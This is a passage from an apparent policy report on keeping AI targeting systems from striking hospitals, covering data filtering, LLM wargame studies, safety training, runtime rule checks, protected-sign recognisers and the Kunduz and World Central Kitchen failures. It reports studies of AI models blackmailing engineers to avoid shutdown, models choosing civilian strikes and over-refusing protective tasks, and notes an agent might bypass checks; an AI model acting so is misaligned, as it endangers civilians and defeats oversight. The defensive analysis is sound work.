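Labelling hospitals as hospitals avoids much of this trouble. If the earlier classifier is given a fourth class, "hospital", and the same building scores 1.5 for it, the shares become 47% barracks, 29% hospital, 17% depot and 6% headquarters. "Barracks" still ranks first, but the model now outputs a probability for "hospital", which the three-class model did not. A rule that blocks a strike when the chance of a protected use is 5% or more can use that probability. A separate recogniser can also supply it and act as a veto at run time.

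One argument for removing hospitals from the data is that an army that wanted to attack them could use the same detector to find them. The argument is weak in most places, because hospitals appear on public maps and their staff usually want people to find them. It is stronger for hidden field clinics in a war where one side is hunting them.

A protected class needs its own training examples. Open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever names the user types in, would take less work, but they did poorly on aerial images in one test. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 images with 80 categories of object. The best one found about a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false. Another, Grounding DINO, had an F1 score of 0.5% when given all 80 names. When Tsourveloudis gave it only the names of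 the objects in each image, about three on average, the score rose to 7.4%. That is still very low, and users would not normally know in advance what an image contains.

These results show that typing "hospital" into a general-purpose detector is not a safeguard. A properly trained hospital class might still work, since none of these detectors had any training on aerial images.

The 80 categories also include "working chimney" and "unworking chimney", which differ only in whether smoke is coming out. A clinic in a former barracks may look no different from a barracks, and training can't teach a model a visual difference that isn't in the image.

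### Removing knowledge from a language model

Language models learn from text, so engineers can try to leave out texts that teach dangerous things. In the most thorough public experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

The filter had up to two stages. The first set aside any document containing two or more blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". The stricter version dropped all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents set aside in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

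The team then tested the models with questions on harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous biology. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline.

The team also tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text, in up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, while the filtered models still lacked the biothreat knowledge.

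But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it. They did well on an open-book test of 1,000 questions, in which each prompt included a research abstract that contained the answer. Models with circuit breaking resisted these open-book prompts. No model resisted both further training and an open-book prompt at once.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology by mixing invented documents into the last phase of training. This did no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' scores on the biothreat questions.

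#### How much of this carries over to targeting

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that only a small share of documents contain. To propose a strike on a hospital, a model needs only a location, a description and a list of available aircraft, and a decision support system puts all of these in the prompt. Targeting is therefore an open-book test, and filtering did not work on tests of that kind.

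Filtering works less well on general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress knowledge but not propensities, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Treating a hospital as just another target looks much more like a propensity than a piece of knowledge.

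Filtering out text about attacks on protected places would also remove valuable material from the training data. A blocklist with the words "hospital" and "strike" would catch commentary on the First Geneva Convention, investigations of the strikes in Mosul and Minab, and many news stories about nurses striking over pay. Losing the commentary and investigations would leave the model with less information about why hospitals are protected and how armies have hit them by mistake.

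Resistance to further training would still be useful, because militaries adapt commercial models to their own data. But the filtered models were protected partly because suitable text was hard to obtain. The biology dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A defence ministry has decades of target files, so it could restore missing knowledge about targeting far more easily than an amateur could assemble training text on pathogens.

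Filtering is better suited to specialised methods that a targeting assistant never needs, such as how to make a nerve agent. In 2026 Anthropic announced research on an alternative that puts a model's dual-use knowledge in separate modules that the operator can switch on or off. That could suit a military that wants one model for several jobs, although someone could switch a disabled module back on.

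### What off-the-shelf models choose to attack

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets when nobody has trained them for the task. The study put GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through a simulated crisis with an air war. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, and another prompt then summarised what had happened. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

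Half of the available actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. The other half included diplomacy, messages and cyber operations.

Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets in each run. Each of these ten targets also had a fixed casualty figure, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, averaged from three real events. Drinkall used these figures for two further measures, the average figure per strike and the figure for the worst strike in each run.

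| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The average casualty figure per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. For the three models together, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have missed the worst behaviour. The choice of model mattered much more than the region. For the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant.

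Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, so 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4% of the maximum. But the menu labeled each target, so the models that attacked a hospital had not misidentified it, and they chose it while military targets were available. A hard constraint would have removed the five civilian options from the menu.

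Drinkall notes that a menu where half the options are strikes may encourage aggression, and that the study did not compare the models with human officers. The models were also general-purpose versions without military training, and all three are now old. The results are evidence that models differ and that their choices can get worse over a long crisis, but they are weaker evidence of how often a model in a real headquarters would propose an unlawful strike.

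The study also describes a test by Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. Such tests are useful, but a model can pass one and still do badly in a simulation. An order to bomb a hospital is easy to recognise as unlawful, but nobody gave such an order in the simulation. The models picked the targets themselves while pursuing some other goal.

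### Which training carries over to unfamiliar cases

Developers can train the model on thousands of cases in which it declines to attack a protected place. Research on a different kind of misbehaviour suggests that this may mostly improve the model's scores on similar cases.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.

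Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for declining reduced the rate of misbehavior to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to roughly 1%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like these, still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Training on cases that resemble the test can therefore hide a problem without solving it.

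A much smaller amount of quite different material, only 3 million tokens, gave the same improvement. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer based on its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer against the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

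In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The format of the training data also matters. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and the team thinks this is largely why the training carried over poorly to tasks that involve software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Targeting software gives a model tables, coordinates and tools, so a model that refuses to help bomb a hospital when asked in a chat may still rank a hospital third on a list of 50 targets if it is labelled only "Site 4471, functional code 43410".

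These experiments were about blackmail and sabotage, so applying them to targeting involves some guesswork. They suggest training a model on the reasons for a protection as well as on refusals. In one example, an officer might ask whether rockets in a basement make a school a lawful target, and the answer would consider how the building is being used now, the military advantage of an attack, any doubt, and the children inside. The training data should include tables and tool calls, and the test should use cases unlike any in the training set.

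Earlier stages of training can also change the result. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. A contractor who replaces the underlying model and repeats the refusal training can't assume that the new model will behave like the old one.

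Training can also make a model refuse too often. A model that learns to avoid any request containing "hospital" and "strike" may refuse to check a target against the no-strike list or to estimate how many patients are in a nearby ward. Both tasks protect people, so a test should count these refusals as failures.

### A clinic that opened yesterday

Even a model that never proposes attacks on buildings identified as clinics can propose a strike on a clinic that opened yesterday in an old barracks. Its training ended months ago, and the target file in its prompt may still list the building as a barracks. Retraining the model every night would help only if someone had reported the clinic, and adding a reported clinic to the no-strike list is much faster.

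Training also can't provide a guarantee that an outside inspector can check. A check against the no-strike list is a short piece of code that an inspector can read and run against every entry. A language model's tendency to refuse is spread across billions of parameters that nobody can read in this way, so the inspector has to rely on a sample of test cases.

If a model handles 3,000 out of 3,000 test cases correctly, the inspector can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Over 5,000 real proposals that involve protected places, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about five wrong approvals. This limit holds only if the real cases resemble the test cases, and they may not if an enemy disguises depots as clinics or the war is in a new region. Kutasov and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own best result, in which a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved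 in none of the dilemmas. They call this result "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

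## Checking rules while the system runs

A check that runs outside the model can give a guarantee that training cannot. It applies the same test whether Claude, Grok or a human analyst proposes the target, so a military command can keep the check when it replaces the model.

### From proposal to verdict

A proposal reaches the rule layer as a record, which should contain the target's outline, the likely error in its position and dated evidence of how people use the site. The layer passes the proposal, blocks it or returns it to staff with a reason. A returned proposal waits until somebody supplies the missing information, and a blocked one stays blocked unless an authorized officer lifts the protection.

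```
CHECK(target, list):
  if the list is missing or over 24 hours old:
      RETURN: "no current list"
  if the outline, position error or evidence of use is missing:
      RETURN: "incomplete"
  if the target is a fixed site and the evidence is over 90 days old:
      RETURN: "old evidence"
  if the official database gives the site a protected type,
     and no officer has approved a change of status:
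      BLOCK
  for each place on the list:
      gap   = distance between the two outlines
      error = combined position error
      if gap <= error:
          BLOCK
      if gap <= 100 m + error, and no approved harm estimate covers it:
          note the place
  if there are noted places:
      RETURN: "estimate harm to these places"
  otherwise:
      PASS
```

The time limits and the 100 metres are examples, but the order of the steps matters. If the list fails to load, a search of it finds no match, and carelessly written software would treat that as clearance to strike. The check therefore looks for missing and outdated data before it looks for protected places.

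The next stage should also require a "pass" before it acts. If it goes ahead whenever it has not received a "block", a crash in the rule layer will let everything through. Each pass should apply to one set of coordinates and one version of the list, and it should expire. The software can then repeat the check just before the strike, in case an analyst has added a clinic to the list since the morning.

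The checking layer should rely as little as possible on the model it checks. If the model labels a site "barracks", comparing that label with a list of protected types does not show that the site is unprotected. The software has to look up the location in the official database. The database can also be wrong, but the model's errors don't affect it.

### How wide the margin should be

Suppose that the list gives a clinic's position to within 15 metres, and the targeting system gives the target's position to within 10. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

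*√(15² + 10²) = √325 ≈ 18 metres*

A command that wants staff to review any strike within 100 metres of a protected place must set the software's threshold to 118 metres, because a clinic that appears to be 110 metres away may be only 92 metres away.

The protection this gives depends on what "to within" means. If 15 and 10 metres are standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, a clinic measured at exactly 118 metres away has about a 16% chance of being closer than 100. If the errors stay within those figures 95% of the time, the chance is about 2.5%. If the figures are absolute limits, both errors could reach their maximum in the same direction, so a strict guarantee requires adding them to get 25 metres, which makes the buffer 125 metres.

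The buffer should return a proposal rather than block it, because an attack near a hospital can be lawful if it passes the proportionality test. A circle with a radius of 118 metres covers about 0.044 square kilometres, so circles around 1,000 protected places could cover up to 44% of a city of 100 square kilometres. If the software blocked every strike inside them, an enemy would soon learn to park its military vehicles there.

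The narrower margin of 18 metres does block a strike, because the software cannot determine whether a strike within that distance would hit the clinic itself. This will stop some lawful attacks. For example, an attack on a barracks 15 metres from a clinic stays blocked until somebody measures the two positions more precisely.

### What the check guarantees

Engineers can state the guarantee exactly:

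*No strike aims at a protected place, provided that the list contains every protected place, every position error stays within its stated limit, and no strike can go ahead without a pass.*

Besides reading and running the code, an inspector can use model checking, a method that examines every situation a formal description of the system allows. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes its use to give guarantees about whether an autonomous aircraft would make and carry out plans that involve ethical decisions. But neither model checking nor inspecting the code can show that the list of protected categories is complete.

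An unreported clinic breaks the first condition, and a hospital wrongly recorded at the coordinates of the city centre breaks the second. The software does not flag either problem.

The third condition is easy to overlook because it concerns the rest of the system rather than the check itself. Somebody can bypass the check by reading coordinates off a screen and radioing them to an aircraft, or a second program may be able to send strike orders directly. An AI agent with broad network access might find such a route by itself. The check therefore belongs at the last point every strike order must pass through. Troops under fire need a lawful way to bypass it, and the software should record each use.

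### Arkin's ethical governor

The idea of a separate module with a veto goes back at least to the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built for a simulated armed drone in 2009. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit them with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The name refers to the governor that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits.

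The governor sits between the software that chooses the drone's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When that software proposes lethal force, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then checks these statements against prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the mission's orders. The drone may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. For example, it must not attack a convoy without an order to attack convoys, even where the law would permit it.

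The governor then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that destroys the target with the least harm. It discards any release point that would break a prohibition, then compares the remaining harm with a table of five levels of military necessity. At the lowest level, any collateral damage rules out the attack, and at the highest, even heavy damage is acceptable. The governor treats prohibitions as hard constraints and proportionality as a trade-off. Arkin's team made up the values in the table for the demonstration.

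In one simulated scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and stopped the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected weapon release points that would have damaged either building, and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

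The cemetery rule was stricter than the law it came from. The law forbids attacks on cultural property, while the rule also forbade attacks on soldiers near it. A programmer who writes "near" instead of "at" changes which attacks the system forbids.

In both scenarios, the drone had already identified the enemy correctly. The design assumes that sensors can distinguish combatants from civilians and reliably estimate the certainty of each identification. The demonstrations therefore tested the governor's logic but not identification, which is the hardest part of the job.

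### Shields and trusted fallbacks

The governor checks one proposed action at a time, which can be too late for a moving weapon. Suppose a drone carrying a warhead flies at 50 metres a second and needs six seconds to turn away. Once it is heading towards a hospital less than 300 metres away, no command can prevent the crash, but a check on the drone's current position would still find nothing wrong.

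Shielding deals with this problem. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Before training, engineers describe the surroundings mathematically and work backwards from the hospital, marking every combination of position and heading from which the drone could no longer avoid it. The shield removes any action that could lead to one of these, both while the software learns and afterwards. If wind makes certainty impossible, the engineers can set a maximum probability of a crash instead.

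A shield still depends on an accurate model of the weapon and its surroundings. If the drone turns more slowly in the cold than the engineers assumed, or the hospital is missing from the map, the drone can still hit the hospital even though the shield's calculation is correct. Shields also suit moving weapons better than software that ranks buildings, because a person usually decides what to do with the ranking.

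Runtime assurance adds a backup program, simple enough to verify, to a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. The complex controller does the normal work while a simple monitor checks for a dangerous condition. If the monitor detects one, control switches to the backup. The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, which takes over only when a crash into the ground is imminent, then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

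The backup for an armed drone might be to hold fire and fly home, and for a decision support system it might be to hand the case to human staff. A missile two seconds from impact may have no harmless backup. The monitor also needs trustworthy information, which is hard to get from a camera. A NASA project on this problem, which ran through fiscal year 2025, developed a runtime assurance framework for computer vision on drones that survey medical emergencies, along with a dataset for recognising people's posture. A system that must recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier needs similar data.

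### A recogniser that can only call off an attack

The ethical governor has to determine when a drone may fire. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed a much narrower device that only identifies when firing is prohibited. They call this "minimally just" AI, or MinAI, and contrast it with Arkin's "maximally just" design.

People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon cannot choose a target or start an attack. It carries a recogniser that looks for protected symbols and places, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight. If one of these appears unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon does not carry out its order and follows a preset failsafe instead.

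Galliott and Scholz argue that a system with a few fixed rules has less to interpret than one that reasons about everything the law permits, so it has fewer ways to introduce a fatal error. If the recogniser wrongly detects a red cross, a lawful attack fails, and if it misses a real one, the result is the same as with an ordinary weapon.

Calling off an attack can also do harm, because a missile in flight has to come down somewhere and the troops who asked for the strike may still be under fire. The designers of the failsafe have to choose where the missile goes, and a field that is empty in winter may be full of farm workers in summer.

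The recogniser can protect places that aren't on any list. If a clinic opens in an old barracks and its staff paint a red cross on the roof, the weapon may detect the cross before any analyst has heard of the clinic. But the Geneva Conventions provide no special emblem for schools, so a symbol recogniser would probably not have helped in Minab. Galliott and Scholz also suggest programming the locations of schools and hospitals into weapons, which would again require an accurate list.

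### Trials of the recogniser

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), Devitt, Scholz and colleagues applied a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN, to video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew boxes around tents, vehicles and red crosses. When the box for a cross lay inside the box for a tent, a simple rule could classify the cross as being on the tent.

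Two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, ran similar trials on detecting surrender. The published pictures show the software detecting a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands some distance from an AK-47. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could also track changes over time, such as someone dropping a gun and raising both hands.

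They published examples without error rates, so the pictures show that detection can work but not how often. They also warn that darkness, dust and cloud can hide a red cross, and that a coloured marking may not stand out on an infrared sensor.

Their paper does set out which combinations of human and machine error matter, on the assumption that either can stop an attack:

| Who perceives protection | The site is protected | The site is a lawful target |
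|---|---|---|
| Both | Attack correctly stopped | False alarm |
| Only the operator | Attack correctly stopped | False alarm |
| Only the machine | Attack correctly stopped | False alarm |
| Neither | Miss: protected site attacked | Attack goes ahead |

When the operator and the machine can each veto an attack, they miss fewer protected sites but stop more lawful attacks. Suppose their errors are independent, and the operator overlooks 10% of protected sites while the machine overlooks 20%. Both then overlook only 2%. If the operator also wrongly protects 5% of lawful targets and the machine 10%, together they stop 14.5% of lawful attacks.

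Errors are often not independent. If the operator and the machine look at the same blurred image, the joint miss rate could be as high as 10%, no better than the operator alone. The operator may also become less careful and overlook, say, 15% of protected sites. The joint rate for independent errors then rises to 3%, still far below 10%. But if smoke or an unfamiliar gesture also makes the machine miss 80%, the joint rate becomes 12%, which is worse than the 10% the operator would miss without the machine.

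#### Athena AI

According to Defence Connect's *TAS an Australian leader in trusted uncrewed and autonomous systems*, a joint project of the same two companies produced Athena AI, a commercial product with military orders in Australia and allied countries. It recognises non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator that a person or object cannot be a target.

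*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers of Athena AI turned the law into software. They began with difficult scenarios from a former military lawyer, then held workshops with lawyers, philosophers and specialists in human behaviour. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months against the performance of the neural networks and any changes in the law. The user can see the system's confidence and its estimate of blast damage. The paper gives no rates for misses or false alarms. The alerts leave the decision with the operator, so Athena AI, as described, gives a warning but does not impose a hard constraint.

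In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether such warnings change what people do. In their study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenarios, with or without labels from Athena AI on the screen. In simple situations, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect on their choices.

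Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the alarm about this technology is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded. The result fits the table above, since a second opinion can prevent a miss only when the first is wrong, and in easy cases the first is usually right. It does not show what happens in smoke or at dusk, when labels would be most useful and probably least reliable.

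### Legal rules outside the model

More recent proposals apply the same idea to AI agents of every kind. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An organisation registers each AI system under a legal person responsible for it. Its governing documents pair ordinary legal text with rules that software can apply. Before the system takes an action, a component called the legal interlock checks the action against these rules and allows it, denies it or escalates it to a person.

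In a military version, the rules of engagement and the mission plan become documents of this kind. Each rule in the plan states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom the system must notify. A commander can require several officers' interlocks to approve some kinds of attack, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force on its own. Each interlock records every verdict and the version of the rules it used, which would help an inquiry establish who approved a strike and on what data.

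AULA also addresses a practical problem in the pseudocode, which is that a drone that has lost its link cannot fetch a current list. Under AULA, the drone carries its rules on a dedicated chip and is authorized to act only within limits on area, time and type of target that the commander set before launch.

The design helps most to meet the condition that nothing can bypass the check. Blycha and colleagues cite a related platform that NVIDIA announced in September 2026. It confines each agent to an isolated part of the computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. Their own contribution is a record of whose authority the agent is acting under, which a technical barrier alone does not establish.

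AULA helps less when its data are wrong. Its interlock rejects data that fail a check of their origin or digital fingerprint, so it would catch a record an enemy had altered. But the record that reportedly labelled the Minab school as part of a naval base came from the Pentagon's own intelligence agency, so it would presumably have passed the check.

The architecture is also largely untested, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. Their detailed military example is a fictional drone for mountain search and rescue, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

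*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) adapts Arkin's idea to civilian robot arms by combining fixed rules with a continuous estimate of ethical risk. The estimate might catch a danger that nobody had written a rule for, but if a neural network produces it, it can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a targeting system, designers could let the estimate stop an action but never override a fixed rule.

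### Rules and context

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines miss the subtle cues that distinguish a civilian from a fighter, or a fighter from someone trying to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this objection but presents such weapons as a step towards less brutal wars. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a similar objection to Arkin's governor. Even people struggle to classify fighters who wear no uniforms, and the governor's rules are useless if the classification is wrong. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* adds that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack was proportionate.

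These objections are strong against a machine that decides when to fire, but weaker against one that can only stop an attack, because the person who chose the target still has to establish that it is lawful. If the machine misses a cue, it adds no risk as long as people check as carefully as they did before. The rule layer can also return the proposal to a person who will judge proportionality, so it does not need to make that judgment itself.

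Part of the objection still holds despite this reply. A wounded man lying still in a ditch may give no sign that a recogniser can detect, and a veto will not protect him if the operator also misses him.

### Hiding behind a protected sign

An enemy who knows that weapons avoid red crosses has a reason to paint one on an ammunition depot. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy under Article 37 of Protocol I, though they accept that many fighters ignore the law. Article 37 covers only killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through such deceit, while Article 38 bans misuse of the emblem more generally.

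Devitt and colleagues' practical reply is better. The recogniser reacts only to a protected sign that the planners did not expect, and the weapon logs the event. Staff can then ask the Red Cross whether it has a facility there. If it does not, the false sign has drawn attention to the depot. They add that software can look for contradictions, such as a red cross on something shaped like a tank. That should prompt a closer look, and satellite images may show other military vehicles nearby.

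A false protective sign should delay an attack, not prevent it. An hour's delay rarely matters when the target is a depot, but a missile launcher can drive away in that time. Commanders have to accept that some targets will escape this way if they want the sign to protect genuine sites at all. If 200 sites in a war zone display a red cross and ten are fakes, weapons that ignored the sign would expose 190 genuine sites to attack in order to reach the ten.

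An enemy can also try to fool the recogniser with markings that people would not notice. In one experiment, researchers added marks that looked like wear to stop signs, and a classifier read every one as a 45 mph speed limit. When another team ran a detector on the altered signs, it recognised them all. Galliott and Scholz attribute the difference to the first team's method, which included cropping the images by hand. They doubt that one marking could defeat a detector from every angle and distance, but call for more research. The experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and tested road signs, so they provide little evidence about hospitals in a war today.

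The reverse attack is more dangerous, because marks that hide a real red cross from the recogniser could get a hospital bombed. A check against the no-strike list does not depend on recognising the emblem, so a command has good reason to use both the list and the recogniser.

### False alarms and the off switch

If the software stops enough lawful attacks, officers will want to turn it off. Devitt and colleagues expect natural false alarms to be infrequent, but in the earlier example, two fairly careful checks together stopped 14.5% of lawful attacks.

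Commands may have enough staff to review the targets that a check wrongly stops. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. If checks had wrongly stopped 15% of them, staff would have had about 51 cases to clear each day. That would take one person's shift at ten minutes a case, or 13 people at two hours a case. The first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have required about three times as many people. A command that plans for this work can keep the check running, but one that gives it to people who are already busy should expect them to try to turn the check off.

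Designers can also separate the reliable checks from the unreliable ones. A match with an accurate entry on the no-strike list is rarely a false alarm, so nobody in the targeting team should be able to disable that check. A recogniser that detects a white flag with 60% confidence will be wrong much more often, and in a decision support system it can return the proposal for a second look. It also helps to record the reason for every false alarm. If most come from imprecise coordinates, better surveying will reduce them without weakening the protection.

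The log should also record how long staff spend on each returned proposal. If they clear nearly all of them within a few seconds each, the check has stopped working, even though it is still switched on.

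## Getting protected status to the people and machines that fire

A hospital can be on the no-strike list with the correct coordinates and still come under fire from a crew that doesn't have the list. Hospitals and aid groups report their positions to armed forces through humanitarian notification, also called deconfliction. Those reports then have to get from the office that receives them to an aircraft crew or drone operator.

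### From the hospital to the cockpit

The path usually has six steps:

1. The hospital sends its coordinates, or an aid group sends the vehicles, passengers and route of a convoy.
2. A liaison office passes the details to the military. In Gaza this is the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), part of Israel's defence ministry.
3. A headquarters puts the place on its no-strike list or writes the convoy's movement into an order.
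4. The headquarters sends the list or order to the units that do the fighting.
5. Each crew loads it into the maps and computers it will use.
6. Just before firing, somebody compares the aim point with it.

If each of the six steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six work only about 74% of the time. A hospital therefore learns very little from the first office's confirmation. A confirmation from the last unit on the path, sent once its computers had loaded the entry, would be more useful.

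*Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), the Israel Defense Forces' review of its own troops' conduct, describes several failures in Gaza that happened late in the process of passing protected status to soldiers. In November 2023, a convoy from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) reached a checkpoint where the soldiers did not know it had received final approval only shortly before setting out. The convoy waited, then turned back without clearance because its members feared being on the road after dark. Other soldiers saw vehicles coming the wrong way along an evacuation route and fired warning shots. Two people in the convoy died, possibly from ricochets.

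In February 2024 soldiers in Khan Yunis fired a shell into an MSF building and killed two women. The soldiers lacked the latest information about the building, and they were behind it while its sign was on the front. The IDF opened no criminal investigation into the shelling. It did open one into the deaths of two paramedics in January 2024, citing alleged failures in coordinating their ambulance's journey.

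Fast operations make these failures more likely. Devitt and colleagues report that most attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition came from dynamic targeting, in which crews have little time to consult a list. The hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent.

### The MSF hospital in Kunduz, 2015

In late September 2015 the Taliban captured most of Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan where MSF ran a trauma hospital. On 29 September the charity emailed the hospital's coordinates to the US Department of Defense, the US Army in Kabul and the Afghan government. MSF (2015) reports that both American recipients confirmed receipt and said they had passed the coordinates on. A United Nations intermediary also confirmed sending them to the NATO mission.

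U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the hospital was correctly entered in the no-strike database. The failures came later, and General John Campbell's *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) describes them in order.

On the night of 2 October an AC-130 gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire. The crew skipped the usual briefing and left without the no-strike data. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the aircraft's computers held the plan for retaking Kunduz, but that planners had never added the no-strike list to it. The first group of troops turned out not to need the gunship, so commanders sent it to support an Afghan operation in Kunduz. On the way its electronics failed, and it could no longer send video or email.

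The Afghan force wanted an attack on a former intelligence headquarters that it believed insurgents were holding. An American controller on the ground gave the crew the correct coordinates. But the crew had moved about eight miles away after what it believed was a missile attack, and at that distance the targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that matched the Afghans' description and found the hospital.

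Later the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, and the coordinates now led to the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description. A sensor operator warned that the target might be wrong and suggested another building, according to Texas Public Radio (2016). Nobody on board saw any hostile activity at the hospital.

One minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield. The staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it. They also believed the troops on the ground needed immediate protection.

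An automatic comparison of those coordinates with the no-strike list would have stopped this strike. Bagram had both, and a computer could have compared them in under a second. Campbell named the lack of a single system for vetting targets against the list as one of the contributing failures.

The intelligence building was about 400 metres from the hospital, so a check of the coordinates in the original request would have found no conflict. Only the crew's actual aim point would have matched the hospital's location. Software that vets target lists or strike requests would miss this kind of mistake, so the last check has to take the aim point from the aircraft's own sensors.

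A rule against firing without a current list might also have worked, but less reliably, because the staff at Bagram would probably have used the exception for troops under fire. A message naming a hospital is much harder to override than a message that the list is missing.

The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF called the NATO mission at 2:19 and reached a special operations officer at Bagram at 2:20. Headquarters did not realize until 2:37 that its own aircraft was attacking the hospital. The US military says the firing lasted about 29 minutes. MSF staff say it lasted an hour or more, and the charity's log includes a text message at 3:13 saying that the strikes had stopped. MSF (2016) counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. Even on the US timeline, a hotline to someone who could order every aircraft over the city to cease fire might have ended the attack 17 minutes sooner.

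### The World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, 2024

On 1 April 2024 a team from the food charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) collected a shipment at a jetty in Gaza and escorted it to a warehouse. Later that night Israeli drones killed seven members of the team. The most detailed official account is the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), by Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin. Binskin could not compel anyone to give evidence, but he watched the unedited drone video, without sound.

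WCK had given the CLA an unusually detailed plan, with the vehicles, the route and photographs of the people. The CLA translated it and sent it to Southern Command, the Israeli headquarters responsible for Gaza. The main order for the operation dealt mostly with the jetty. The convoy's movements were in an annex, which the command distributed separately some hours later, and the details never reached the brigade or the drone operator.

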